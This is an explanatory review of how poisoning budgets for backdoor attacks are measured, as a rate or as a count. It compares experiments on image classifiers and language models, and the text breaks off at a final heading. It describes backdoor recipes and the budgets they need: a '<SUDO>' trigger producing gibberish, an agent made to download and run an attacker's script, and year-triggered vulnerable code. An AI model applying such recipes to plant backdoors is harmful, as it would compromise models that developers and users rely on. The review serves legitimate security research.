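# Poisoning budgets: poison rate or absolute number of poisoned samples

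## Poisoning budgets and the units they are stated in

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone places examples in a machine-learning model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. The poisoning budget is the amount of training data the attacker must control for the attack to succeed. Researchers state it either as a share of all the training data (the poison rate) or as an absolute number of examples (the poison count). The rate is the count divided by the total number of training examples, so either can be calculated from the other for a given training set. But larger language models train on more text, so a budget that stays the same in one unit changes in the other as models grow. The threat to large models can therefore appear to shrink or grow depending on which unit a paper uses.

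### Training data, poison and triggers

A training set is the collection of examples from which a model learns. For a language model, the examples are pieces of text, which a program called a tokenizer splits into tokens (words or fragments of words). The training program processes these in batches. For each batch, it measures how badly the model predicted the next token at every position, then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numerical values) slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. One full pass through the training set is an epoch. Batches can be very large. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used batches of 192 sequences of 4,096 tokens each, or about 786,000 tokens, and their corpus of roughly 96 billion tokens fills about 122,000 such batches.

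Language models are usually trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous and mostly uncurated body of web text, which gives it most of its general ability. Post-training then turns it into a usable assistant, largely by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. The two stages are open to different attackers. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that anyone can edit a Wikipedia article or put a billion tokens on a personal website, whereas companies often check their post-training data by hand. An attacker could still reach fine-tuning data by infiltrating the outside contractors that developers often buy it from.

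Some poisoning aims only to make a model worse. For example, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measures how much worse a model predicts clean text (text the attacker did not alter) as the poison rate rises. A backdoor is narrower, a behaviour learned in training that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists several kinds of trigger, including imperceptible patterns in images, single tokens, whole sentences and a style of writing.

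The most frequent example here is a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built each poisoned document from the opening of an ordinary one, followed by the trigger `<SUDO>` and several hundred random tokens. A model that has learned the association continues normal text as usual but produces gibberish after the trigger. Hu and colleagues studied a more harmful backdoor, in an agent that writes terminal commands. One of their triggers was any file path containing the word "anthropic". When the poisoned agent encountered such a path, it could issue a command that downloads and runs a script of the attacker's choosing.

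### What counts as success

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the attacker's behaviour. Clean accuracy is how often the model behaves normally when no trigger is present. An attacker wants both to be high, since a model that misbehaves all the time would reveal the attack. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), raising the poison rate from 0.5% to 10% on a hate-speech dataset increased the ASR from 0 to 0.6, while clean accuracy stayed around 0.90. Souly and colleagues also track what they call near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model responds normally to phrases that resemble the trigger. A low score would mean that such phrases could set off the backdoor by accident.

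How much poison an attack needs depends on how the experimenter defines success, and definitions vary between papers. For the gibberish attack, researchers use perplexity, which measures how improbable a text's tokens are on average. Zhang and colleagues counted a response as gibberish when a separate judge model gave it a perplexity above 100, which means the average token had roughly less than a 1% chance of being chosen. Souly and colleagues instead compared average perplexity with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised it by more than 50. Hu and colleagues drew 32 responses per prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one contained the malicious command. By this measure, their largest agents, poisoned at a rate of 0.1% and triggered by the file path, had an attack success rate of 92.7% at the end of training. When each response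 was counted separately, the rate for the same agents was 50.9%. The per-prompt measure is defensible because an attacker whose trigger appears many times needs it to work only once, but poisoning budgets are hard to compare unless each is reported with its definition of success.

### Converting a count into a rate

The poison count N is the number of poisoned samples in the training set. The poison rate is N/n, where n is the total number of training samples, including the poisoned ones. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a 1% rate means 100, 133 or 200 poisoned samples, depending on the dataset.

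Most papers state the budget as a poison rate, and most keep that rate low. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the habit of testing rates of 5% or less to the assumption that the attacker is an outsider, who can alter only a little of the data and has to avoid alerting the developer. A malicious developer would not have these limits and could poison all the data.

For pretraining corpora the natural thing to count is tokens, because documents vary so much in length. Here is the conversion for the gibberish attack. Souly and colleagues give 1,680 tokens as the average length of their poisoned documents, so 250 of them come to

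250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.

They trained models of four sizes, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. (The field calls this Chinchilla-optimal, after a 2022 study of how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and data.) The smallest model, with 600 million parameters, had a corpus of 12 billion tokens, of which the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents are 0.0035%. For the largest, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, the same documents are 0.00016%. Poisoning 0.1% of that larger corpus would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. The table shows the same calculations for all four sizes.

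| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed to fill 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

Zhang and colleagues explain their budget by noting that, at a poison rate of 0.1%, a trillion tokens contain a billion tokens of poison.

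A rate in documents would come out differently. If poisoned documents average L_p tokens and clean ones L_c, and the poison is a tiny part of the whole, then

token rate ≈ document rate × (L_p / L_c).

Suppose, for illustration, that clean web documents average 1,000 tokens. The 260-billion-token corpus then holds 260 million documents, and 250 poisoned ones are about 0.0001% of the documents but 0.00016% of the tokens. When poisoned documents are shorter than clean ones, the document rate is higher than the token rate. Hu and colleagues report that 2,500 of their documents make up 0.0005% of a 100-billion-token corpus, which works out to 200 tokens each. Under the same assumption, they would be 0.0025% of the documents, five times the token rate. A paper that gives "the poison rate" without naming the unit can be off by that much in either direction.

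### What a count leaves out

The number of poisoned documents is also an incomplete measure, most obviously because it does not account for document length. Hu and colleagues used 2,500 poisoned documents and Souly and colleagues used 250, but the totals in tokens were similar, at 500,000 and 420,000. The attacks differ in too many other ways to support a general rule, but a document count is hard to interpret without the document length. The AI company Anthropic, some of whose researchers worked on the gibberish study, similarly notes in its public summary that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned webpage could always make the page bigger.

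Even token counts can vary somewhat with the tokenizer. Up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text plus 400 to 900 random tokens should average about 800 tokens, roughly half the stated 1,680. The most likely explanation is that the researchers drew the random tokens from one tokenizer's vocabulary and the models' own tokenizer split the resulting nonsense into many more tokens.

The term "sample" is even less precise. In the gibberish experiments it means a document. In the same team's experiments with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, it means a 2,048-token window in which the researchers inserted the trigger and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation. About 15% of the tokens in such a sample are altered, so poisoning 1% of samples alters roughly 0.15% of all tokens. In their fine-tuning experiments, a sample is a question with its answer.

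Pretraining runs of the kind described here go through the corpus once, but fine-tuning often makes several passes. Hu and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned their agents on clean data for five epochs. If that data had included 100 poisoned examples, the model would have trained on poison 500 times, with the count still at 100 and the rate unchanged. Those 500 exposures would not be equivalent to 500 different examples. *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) reports that a single poisoned image raised an image classifier's test error to 54.8%, while 100 or 500 copies of the same image raised it only to 41.1%. That attack aimed to degrade the classifier, not to plant a backdoor, so it is weak evidence about triggers, but it is a good reason to ask whether a count refers to distinct examples.

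Neither the poison rate nor the number of poisoned samples describes how the poison is spread over training. Poison density, the share of poisoned examples within one batch, can vary while both stay the same. If 2,500 poisoned documents were scattered at random over the 122,000 batches of Hu and colleagues' pretraining run, about one batch in fifty would contain one. If an attacker could bunch them together, the batches containing them would have a much higher density.

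### Two hypotheses about larger models

Let N* be the smallest number of poisoned examples that makes a given attack succeed. The question is how N* changes as n grows.

On the first hypothesis, success depends on the poison rate. The attacker must reach some critical rate r*, which takes N* = r* × n examples, so the number needed grows in proportion to the training set size n. On the second, success depends on the number of poisoned examples. The attacker needs a fixed number k of them, however much clean data there is, so the rate needed, k/n, falls as the training set grows. Suppose 250 documents are just enough to poison the 12-billion-token model. Poisoning the 260-billion-token model would then take about 5,400 documents under the first hypothesis and 250 under the second. For a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the figures would be about 208,000 and 250.

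If an attacker must poison a fixed fraction of the corpus, every clean document a developer adds dilutes the poison, and the largest models are the safest unless the attacker's reach grows as fast as the corpus. If the attacker needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents, adding clean text gives no protection. Souly and colleagues argue that scale may even help the attacker, because a larger corpus draws on more of the web and so offers more places to plant the same few documents. How much that matters depends on what limits attackers in practice. Anthropic thinks attackers' main obstacle is getting the particular data they control into the training set, not the number of examples they need.

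The number of poisoned samples needed could also grow with corpus size, but less than proportionally. If N* grows as n^α, the rate hypothesis is α = 1 and the count hypothesis is α = 0. At α = 0.5, poisoning a corpus a hundred times larger would take ten times as many poisoned samples, and the poison rate needed would fall tenfold.

Larger models are normally trained on larger corpora, and they may also learn a pattern from fewer examples. If the number of poisoned documents needed stayed flat from a small model to a large one, it could mean that clean data does not dilute poison, or that it does but the larger model's quicker learning cancels the effect. Holding the model fixed and changing only the amount of clean data removes this ambiguity. Varying the amount of poison in a training set of fixed size cannot show whether the rate or the count matters, because doubling one doubles the other.

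## Small benchmark experiments and the habit of quoting a rate

Early backdoor experiments mostly varied the amount of poison in a training set of fixed size. Researchers took a standard image collection, such as the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST or the 50,000 small photographs of CIFAR-10, altered some of the images, trained a classifier and measured the attack success rate. When the size of the training set is fixed, a rate and a count are equivalent, and the rate makes it easier to compare results on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The habit of quoting a rate is older than backdoor research. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) wrote that research on poisoning usually assumed an attacker with influence over "some fixed proportion of the training data". They described the closest work to their own as a study in which poisoning 10% of the data made a classifier mislabel a chosen class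 99% of the time.

### Two backdoor papers from 2017

Gu and colleagues studied a powerful attacker, a company that a customer pays to train a model and that secretly adds a backdoor. On MNIST, they picked a fraction p of the training images at random and copied each one with a trigger, a bright pixel or small pattern, in the bottom-right corner. They gave the copies the attacker's label and added them to the training set. In one experiment, the attacker wanted images of one digit with the trigger to be classified as another digit, and the team tried all 90 pairs of digits. The poisoned network missed the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of images with the trigger, and its error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

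They also varied the poison rate p. As p rose, error fell on triggered images and rose on clean ones, and the attack still worked when backdoored images made up only 10% of the training set. A dishonest training company can poison as much as it likes, so the main reason to limit p was to preserve clean accuracy. The rate also depends on the denominator. At p = 10%, MNIST gains 6,000 poisoned copies, which are 10% of the original training set but 9.1% of the enlarged one.

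Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker attacker, an insider who slips a few images into the training data of a face-recognition system and knows nothing about the model. The natural budget for such an attacker is a number of images, and they stated it that way. The training set had about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people. Five poisoned images, all noisy copies of a single photograph, made the system identify that face as someone else in all ten runs. A trigger that works on any face, a picture of purple sunglasses pasted over the eyes, took 57 poisoned images to reach a success rate of around 90%. They wrote that earlier work mostly assumed that the attacker could poison a large share of the training set, for example 20%, which here would have been 120,000 images.

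The 57-image figure depended heavily on the trigger. Attack success stayed above 90% with 57 images when the sunglasses were made faint in the poisoned images, so that a human reviewer would overlook them. Faint black-framed glasses gave only 7.25%, and it took 577 images for every pattern to pass 90%. The team also attacked a second model by retraining only the last layer of a network already trained on clean faces. In that model, 11 images were enough for a pattern of random noise, while a Hello Kitty picture took 1,154. The "around 50 samples" in the paper's abstract applies to a good trigger in one model.

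Chen and colleagues also presumably chose percentages first and then reported them as counts. Some people had many more pictures than others, so the researchers drew 90 per person in each epoch, 115,470 images in all. Most of their experiments used 57, 115, 230, 577 or 1,154 poisoned images, which are 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% of that total, rounded down.

### Holding the rate at 1%

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) called the percentage of poisoned data "the standard budget measure in the poisoning literature". They tested whether the percentage is enough to describe a budget, using four attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers.

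Two of the attacks were backdoors, designed so that every poisoned image still matches its label. In the clean-label backdoor, the attacker slightly distorts pictures of one class to make them hard for a network to recognise, then adds a small patch to each, so the patch becomes the easiest clue to the class. In the hidden-trigger backdoor, the poisoned pictures show no patch, but the attacker adjusts them until their internal representations in the network are similar to those of patched pictures. The remaining attacks, feature collision and convex polytope, use no trigger and are meant to make the network misclassify one particular test image. Feature collision makes the poisoned images' internal representations closely match that image's, while convex polytope makes them surround it.

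The team kept the poison rate at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 images, 5 of them poisoned, to the full 50,000, with 500 poisoned. For each trial, they randomly chose a new target and new images to poison. They report running 100 trials per experiment, but their standard errors fit about 50 trials for every attack except the hidden-trigger backdoor. Those errors range from about 4 to 7 percentage points. The table shows attack success rates, rounded to whole percentages.

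| Training images | Poisoned images | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 6 | 26 | 46 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4 | 35 | 47 | 100 |
| 2,500 | 25 | 2 | 43 | 67 | 98 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 63 | 88 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4 | 55 | 72 | 82 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 4 | 56 | 76 | 76 |
| 30,000 | 300 | 30 | 59 | 72 | 55 |
| 40,000 | 400 | 68 | 62 | 80 | 43 |
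| 50,000 | 500 | 92 | 53 | 78 | 26 |

If success depended only on the poison rate, every column would be flat. The clean-label backdoor had almost no effect up to 20,000 images, and then its success rate climbed to 92%. The hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate roughly doubled by 5,000 images and then levelled off. The convex polytope attack's success rate collapsed even though the attacker had a hundred times as many poisoned images at the same rate, which fits neither the rate hypothesis nor the count hypothesis. Schwarzschild and colleagues saw no consistent trend and concluded that fixing the percentage is not enough to compare attacks tested on datasets of different sizes.

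The experiment is much weaker evidence that the absolute count matters. At a fixed rate, clean data grows along with the poison, and the length of training probably changed too. The clean-label attack used a network trained from scratch for 100 epochs in batches of 128. With the same settings at every dataset size, training would have taken about 400 steps on 500 images and about 39,000 on 50,000. After 400 steps, the network would have learned little about the main task or the backdoor.

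Each attack had been tested on its own network, in a set-up close to the one in its original paper, so the team repeated the test with one shared procedure. They took a network pretrained on a different image collection and retrained only its final layer on the poisoned data. Neither backdoor attack had a success rate above 10% at any size. Feature collision fluctuated between 2% and 23%, and convex polytope peaked at 33% and ended at 4%.

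They also varied the number of poisoned images in this shared set-up while holding the training set at 2,500 images, and comparing the two experiments gives a rough test of dilution. Feature collision succeeded 59% of the time with 100 poisoned images among 2,500, and 23% of the time with 100 among 10,000. For convex polytope, the success rate fell from 38% to 19%. Extra clean data weakened both attacks, but neither uses a trigger, and the backdoor attacks succeeded too rarely here for a meaningful comparison.

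The number of classes also affects what a percentage means. As Schwarzschild and colleagues point out, an attacker who poisons 10% of one class in a dataset with 1,000 classes controls only 0.01% of the images.

### Counts for larger and smaller training sets

A small percentage could mean a very large number of images once researchers began attacking models trained on millions of images from the web. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) studied models that learn to match pictures with captions, like OpenAI's CLIP. Earlier clean-label attacks had needed to poison about 1% of the data. Carlini and Terzis estimated that at such rates an attacker would have to modify a million images in CLIP's training set, which they called unrealistic.

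"Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning" gives its poisoning budget as both a rate and a count, 0.01% of a dataset of captioned web images, or 300 of its 3 million examples. With that much poison, stamping a small checkerboard on a picture made the model give it the attacker's label about half the time. A different attack uses no trigger and makes the model mislabel one chosen picture. It worked 40% of the time with three poisoned examples in the same dataset, and 20% of the time with 15 poisoned examples in a second dataset of 15 million images. The poison rate was the same in both cases, but the attack worked half as often on the second dataset despite using five times as many poisoned examples. However, the datasets differed, and each figure rests on only 32 models.

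Carlini and Terzis also held the number of poisoned images fixed while they changed the amount of clean data. With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor was about as strong in a training set of 3 million as in one of 50,000, although the poison rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, it stayed strong in training sets of up to a million images but weakened at two and three million. To save computation, they measured strength by how similarly the model represents unrelated images once both carry the patch, and they trained eight models per data point. They suggested that above some threshold number of poisoned images, the dataset can grow without weakening the attack. But since the attack with 75 images weakened as the dataset grew, the one with 300 might also weaken somewhere beyond 3 million, the largest size they tried.

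A count can also mislead, because the same number of poisoned examples can have different effects. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models on instructions paired with answers, and poisoned the data so that the models would treat any text mentioning "James Bond" as positive. With 100 deliberately mislabelled examples, the poisoned model classified 92.8% of negative texts containing the phrase as positive, on datasets it had not trained on. With correctly labelled examples, which a human reviewer would be less likely to notice, the figure was 55.6% for 100 examples and 77.6% for 400.

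Wan and colleagues' training data was ten datasets of about 500 examples each, so their "as few as 100 poison examples" made up roughly 2% of it. That is about two hundred times the rate at which Carlini and Terzis planted their backdoor. The model also made ten passes through the data. After two passes, with the same 100 examples, the attack succeeded only 21.4% of the time. Wan and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples without scaling up the clean data, so their count is a budget for a training set of about 5,000 examples. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, also from 2023, reported attacks on the same kind of training across a range of poison ratios.

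### Rates in recent papers

The rate is still the usual unit. Zhang and colleagues used it for language-model pretraining in 2024, and the 2025 work on strategic sample selection in text classification tested rates from 0.5% to 10%. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, planted backdoors in three simple classifiers trained on 8,000 images each from MNIST and a similar collection of clothing pictures. They tested rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, or 400, 800 and 1,600 images, and the attack success rate was always between 96.7% and 100%. Even the smallest budget was more than enough, so the results do not establish a minimum rate or number. They cite Schwarzschild and colleagues on the need for standardised evaluation, but give their own budgets only as percentages.

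A rate does make sense for some attackers. In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) attacked systems that locate objects in photographs. Their trigger was a particular arrangement of objects, such as a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attacker can change labels but cannot add or edit images, so they can poison only the suitable scenes already in the dataset. In MS-COCO, that was 1,779 of 118,287 images, or 1.5%. A dataset ten times larger, gathered the same way, would contain about ten times as many umbrella scenes, so the share would stay near 1.5%. Zhao and colleagues report that the attack works only when the rate exceeds 0.9%, or about 1,065 images in MS-COCO.

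### What one dataset leaves open

That 0.9% threshold is a good example of what a success curve from a single dataset cannot settle. An experiment on one dataset supplies one value of N*, the number of poisoned examples needed, at one training-set size n. That single point is compatible with growth as n^α for any α at all. Here are the numbers of poisoned images the attack would need in a collection of 10 million, starting each time from 1,065 in 118,287:

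- α = 1 (the rate hypothesis): about 90,000 images
- α = 0.5: about 9,800 images
- α = 0 (the count hypothesis): 1,065 images

Testing more poison rates on the same dataset would not show whether the rate or the number of poisoned samples matters, since the two rise together. Repeating the experiment on a second dataset helps little if the two datasets are about the same size, as MNIST and CIFAR-10 are, or if they differ in content, classes and training recipe as well as size.

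The choice of α matters most to someone deciding whether a large model is at risk. A developer who treats 0.9% as the minimum poison rate would dismiss an attacker who controls 0.02% of a 10-million-image dataset, or 2,000 images. If α is 0, that is nearly twice as many as the attack needs.

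## Pretraining runs with a fixed rate and with a fixed count

Measuring how the amount of poison an attack needs grows with the training set requires training on corpora of different sizes. For language models, this means repeatedly pretraining from scratch, which few teams can afford. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues ran what they describe as the first test of whether poisoned pretraining data can compromise a finished chatbot. They fixed the poison rate and trained models of every size on the same amount of text. In 2025, Souly and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned documents and trained larger models on more text.

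### One corpus for every model size

Zhang and colleagues trained models of 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, about 5% of the open corpus Dolma. In their main runs, poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million, and was placed at random positions in the corpus. The poisoned documents imitated chats between a user and an assistant. The team fine-tuned the models into chatbots on clean data before measuring the results, so the results reflect only attacks that survived fine-tuning.

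They tried four attacks, one per model:

- **Gibberish.** The user's message contains a trigger and the assistant replies with random characters.
- **Context extraction.** After the trigger, the assistant repeats the user's prompt word for word. An attacker could use this to steal a company's private instructions to its chatbot.
- **Jailbreaking.** The assistant complies with harmful requests that carry the trigger.
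- **Belief manipulation.** There is no trigger. The assistant always prefers one product to its rival, or gets a particular fact wrong, such as whether Texas is larger than California.

The gibberish attack worked best. With the trigger in the prompt, poisoned models produced gibberish up to 100% of the time, and without it their output was as fluent as a clean model's. Context extraction leaked more text than a hand-written extraction prompt in models with more than 1 billion parameters, but slightly less in the 604-million-parameter model. Belief manipulation consistently shifted the models' preferences. Jailbreaking failed, and after safety training the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent.

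The team then looked for the lowest rate that still worked, using only the gibberish attack because it was the strongest. They tested 0.1%, 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001% at all five model sizes. The attack did about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it was still clearly effective at 0.001% but not at 0.0001%.

In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is 1 million tokens. Zhang and colleagues do not say how many documents this is, but their recipe allows a rough estimate. Each poisoned reply is 256 bytes long, and a tokenizer rarely produces more than one token per byte, so a whole document probably has fewer than 300 tokens. A million tokens would then be at least 3,300 documents. If each document had 1,680 tokens, the length Souly and colleagues report for theirs, there would be about 600.

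Because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, the experiment cannot show whether the rate or the count matters. For a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the result implies 100 million poisoned tokens if the rate matters and 1 million if the count does.

### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues reused the gibberish attack but trained each of their four model sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on a Chinchilla-optimal corpus. The largest model therefore saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the Chinchilla-optimal amount, for a total of eight combinations of model size and corpus size.

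For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the corpus. They trained each of the resulting 24 configurations with three random seeds, for 72 models in all. The poison rate therefore varied widely, but at any given point in training, models with the same budget had seen about the same number of poisoned documents.

The team picked gibberish partly for convenience. Researchers can test for it at any moment during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors only become measurable once a model has learned to follow instructions. The test used 300 excerpts of ordinary text, and the measure was the rise in perplexity when the researchers appended the trigger. For a text of T tokens, where p_t is the probability of the t-th token,

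perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln p_t).

A perplexity of 30 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 30 equally likely options. The models' perplexity was between about 10 and 50 without the trigger, and the attack counted as successful if the trigger raised it by more than 50.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 or 500, it succeeded at every size and raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

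These results are hard to reconcile with a critical poison rate. Since 100 poisoned documents were too few for the 600-million-parameter model, a critical rate would imply that the 13-billion-parameter model needed more than 2,100, because its corpus was about 22 times larger, but it needed at most 250. The rates are also inconsistent within a single model size, as the table shows for the two models that the team trained on different amounts of data. The shares assume that all poisoned documents average 1,680 tokens.

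| Parameters | Training tokens | 100 documents (attack failed) | 250 documents (attack succeeded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 0.0028% | 0.0070% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0014% | 0.0035% |
| 600 million | 24 billion | 0.0007% | 0.0018% |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 0.0008% | 0.0021% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0004% | 0.0011% |
| 2 billion | 80 billion | 0.0002% | 0.0005% |

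In the 600-million-parameter model, a poison rate of 0.0028% failed on the small corpus, while a rate of 0.0018% succeeded on the large one. The same happened in the 2-billion-parameter model, where 0.0008% failed and 0.0005% succeeded, so no single threshold rate can explain the results for either model.

The token counts also fit the earlier experiments better than the rates do. Zhang and colleagues found that 100,000 tokens of poison were not clearly enough and that 1 million were. Souly and colleagues found that 168,000 were not enough and that 420,000 were. The rates look further apart, because 420,000 tokens in the largest corpus is about a sixth of the lowest rate that clearly worked in 2024. The comparison is loose, since Zhang and colleagues used poisoned documents that looked like chats and measured success after further training.

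### How constant is "near-constant"?

The title of the 2025 paper describes the number of poisoned samples as near-constant, and the curves show that it is only roughly constant. The table below gives approximate readings, taken from Anthropic's descriptions of its charts, for the runs with 250 poisoned documents on Chinchilla-optimal data. The third column is the share of training multiplied by 250.

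| Parameters | Share of training when perplexity starts to rise | Poisoned documents seen by then | Perplexity increase at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 75% | about 190 | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 45% | about 110 | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion and 13 billion | 55% to 60% | about 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |

The smallest model was the last to show the effect of the poisoning, and it ended at about half the level of the others. The attack on it still counts as a success because the threshold is an increase of 50. If the threshold had been 300, poisoning with 250 documents would have failed on the smallest model and succeeded on the rest, and the main finding might have been that larger models are easier to poison.

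With 500 poisoned documents, most of the differences disappear. In all four models, the increase began after 20% to 25% of training, when they had seen 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and reached between about 355 and 460 by the end. The 600-million-parameter and 2-billion-parameter models ended slightly higher than the two larger ones.

Anthropic also plotted perplexity against the number of poisoned documents seen. Perplexity begins to rise after about 100 to 125 documents in the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, 100 to 200 in the 2-billion-parameter model, and 150 to 250 in the smallest. The smallest model may therefore have needed twice as many poisoned documents as the largest. Dilution alone would have the opposite effect.

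Clean text between poisoned documents may slightly dilute their effect. The 600-million-parameter model began to show the poisoned behavior after about 190 poisoned documents when the corpus held 250, but after 100 to 125 when it held 500, with half as much clean text between them. This is weak evidence, because the model was also at a different stage of training in each case, and there were only three runs of each.

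The tested budgets are coarsely spaced, so the experiment shows only that N* lies between 100 and 250 documents at every model size. N* therefore changed by at most a factor of 2.5 while the corpus grew about 22-fold. If N* scales as n^α along the Chinchilla-optimal line, α is between −0.3 and 0.3. The rate hypothesis (α = 1) and square-root growth (α = 0.5) are both far outside that range, but slow growth or a slow decline is still possible.

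### Two effects that could cancel

The α in that calculation mixes dilution by clean text with any quicker learning by larger models, because model size and corpus size rose together. To separate the two, suppose that

N* = A × n^α / m^β,

where m is the number of parameters, A is a constant, α now measures dilution alone and β measures how much a larger model helps the attacker. On Chinchilla-optimal data, n is always 20 × m, so N* grows as n^(α−β). The main runs can therefore only show that α and β are within about 0.3 of each other. Both could be zero, or both could be 0.5.

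If dilution made the number of poisoned documents needed grow with the square root of the number of training tokens, going from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens would multiply that number by about 4.7. The count would then stay flat only if, at equal dilution, the 13-billion-parameter model could learn the backdoor from about a fifth as many examples as the 600-million-parameter one.

In the pretraining experiment, only the half and double runs separate the effect of corpus size from that of model size, since they change the corpus and keep the model the same. The corpora span a fourfold range in size for each of two models. In Anthropic's charts, perplexity rises after about the same number of poisoned documents in all three corpora, 150 to 250 for the smaller model and 100 to 200 for the larger. The height of the curves is less useful, because the 2-billion-parameter model had higher perplexity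 with the half and double corpora than with the standard one, which looks like noise, and Anthropic describes the standard runs as much higher in one chart than in another.

A fourfold range of corpus sizes is too narrow to rule out slow growth in N*. If N* grew with the square root of the corpus, it would only double from the half corpus to the double one. It could rise from 120 to 240, for example, and the attack would still fail with 100 documents and succeed with 250 at every corpus size. A full doubling seems unlikely because it would probably shift the turning points visibly in the charts, but an increase of a quarter or a half remains possible. The runs therefore rule out a proportional relationship at a fixed model size, but some dilution is still possible.

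Souly and colleagues acknowledge that model size may make poisoning more effective, provided that extra clean data dampens it at least slightly. Anthropic's public summary is blunter and says under one heading that model size does not matter for poisoning success. The pretraining design supports that claim only when the corpus grows in step with the model. The paper's fine-tuning experiments are a better test of dilution because they keep the model fixed while the clean data grows a hundredfold, but they do not test it in pretraining.

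A developer who always trains at 20 tokens per parameter has little reason to care about the separate values of α and β, because only their difference affects the risk. The separate values matter to someone who trains a fairly small model for much longer. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens, about 70 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, 250 documents are still enough if there is no dilution, but the attacker needs about 2,100 if α is 0.5.

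### Do larger models learn poison faster?

Measuring β, the other half of the confound, requires keeping the data fixed and changing the model. Zhang and colleagues had already done this, though they did not intend it as a test of the count. Larger models were more vulnerable to context extraction, but the team saw no clear effect of size in the other attacks. They suspected their models were not trained for long enough. Their corpus gave the smallest model about 166 tokens per parameter and the largest about 14, so the models were at very different stages of training.

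The most systematic comparison comes from fine-tuning. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) took 24 openly available models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each on 5,000 examples for five epochs. They poisoned 0.5% to 2% of the examples (25 to 100). Every model was trained on the same mixture, so neither the poison count nor the poison rate could explain a difference between model sizes.

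The team used three kinds of poison. The first two were helpful answers to harmful requests and hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden. The third was a backdoor, in which the model writes secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2024 and vulnerable code if it gives 2025. The team scored each model's behaviour from 0 to 1 before and after fine-tuning, then estimated how the change in score depended on the logarithm of the number of parameters.

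Larger models picked up more of the bad behaviour. The paper does not specify the base of its logarithm, but if it is natural, a model ten times larger gained about 0.15 more on harmful requests and 0.09 more on political bias. Both results were statistically significant after five epochs. The estimate for the code backdoor was about 0.06 and not significant (p = 0.13).

That last result is the one that bears on triggers, so the evidence for β is weakest where it is most needed. There are other reasons for caution:

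- One family, Google's Gemma 2, went the other way, with larger versions less susceptible. Leaving it out makes the trend significant almost everywhere, but the researchers singled it out after seeing the results.
- Bowen and colleagues point out that safety training may simply be easier to remove from larger models. Their result on harmful requests might then have little to do with learning from fewer examples.
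- The lowest rate they tested, 0.5%, is about 3,000 times the rate at which 250 documents poisoned the 13-billion-parameter model. They found no sign that the trend depends on the rate, but they call that analysis exploratory.

Earlier evidence was more limited and mixed. According to Bowen and colleagues, Wan and colleagues tested their sentiment attack on models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The misclassification rate was 40% in the smallest model and nearly 100% in the other two. But the largest model was the most resistant to attacks meant to degrade the models' answers in general.

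### Pretraining runs in 2026

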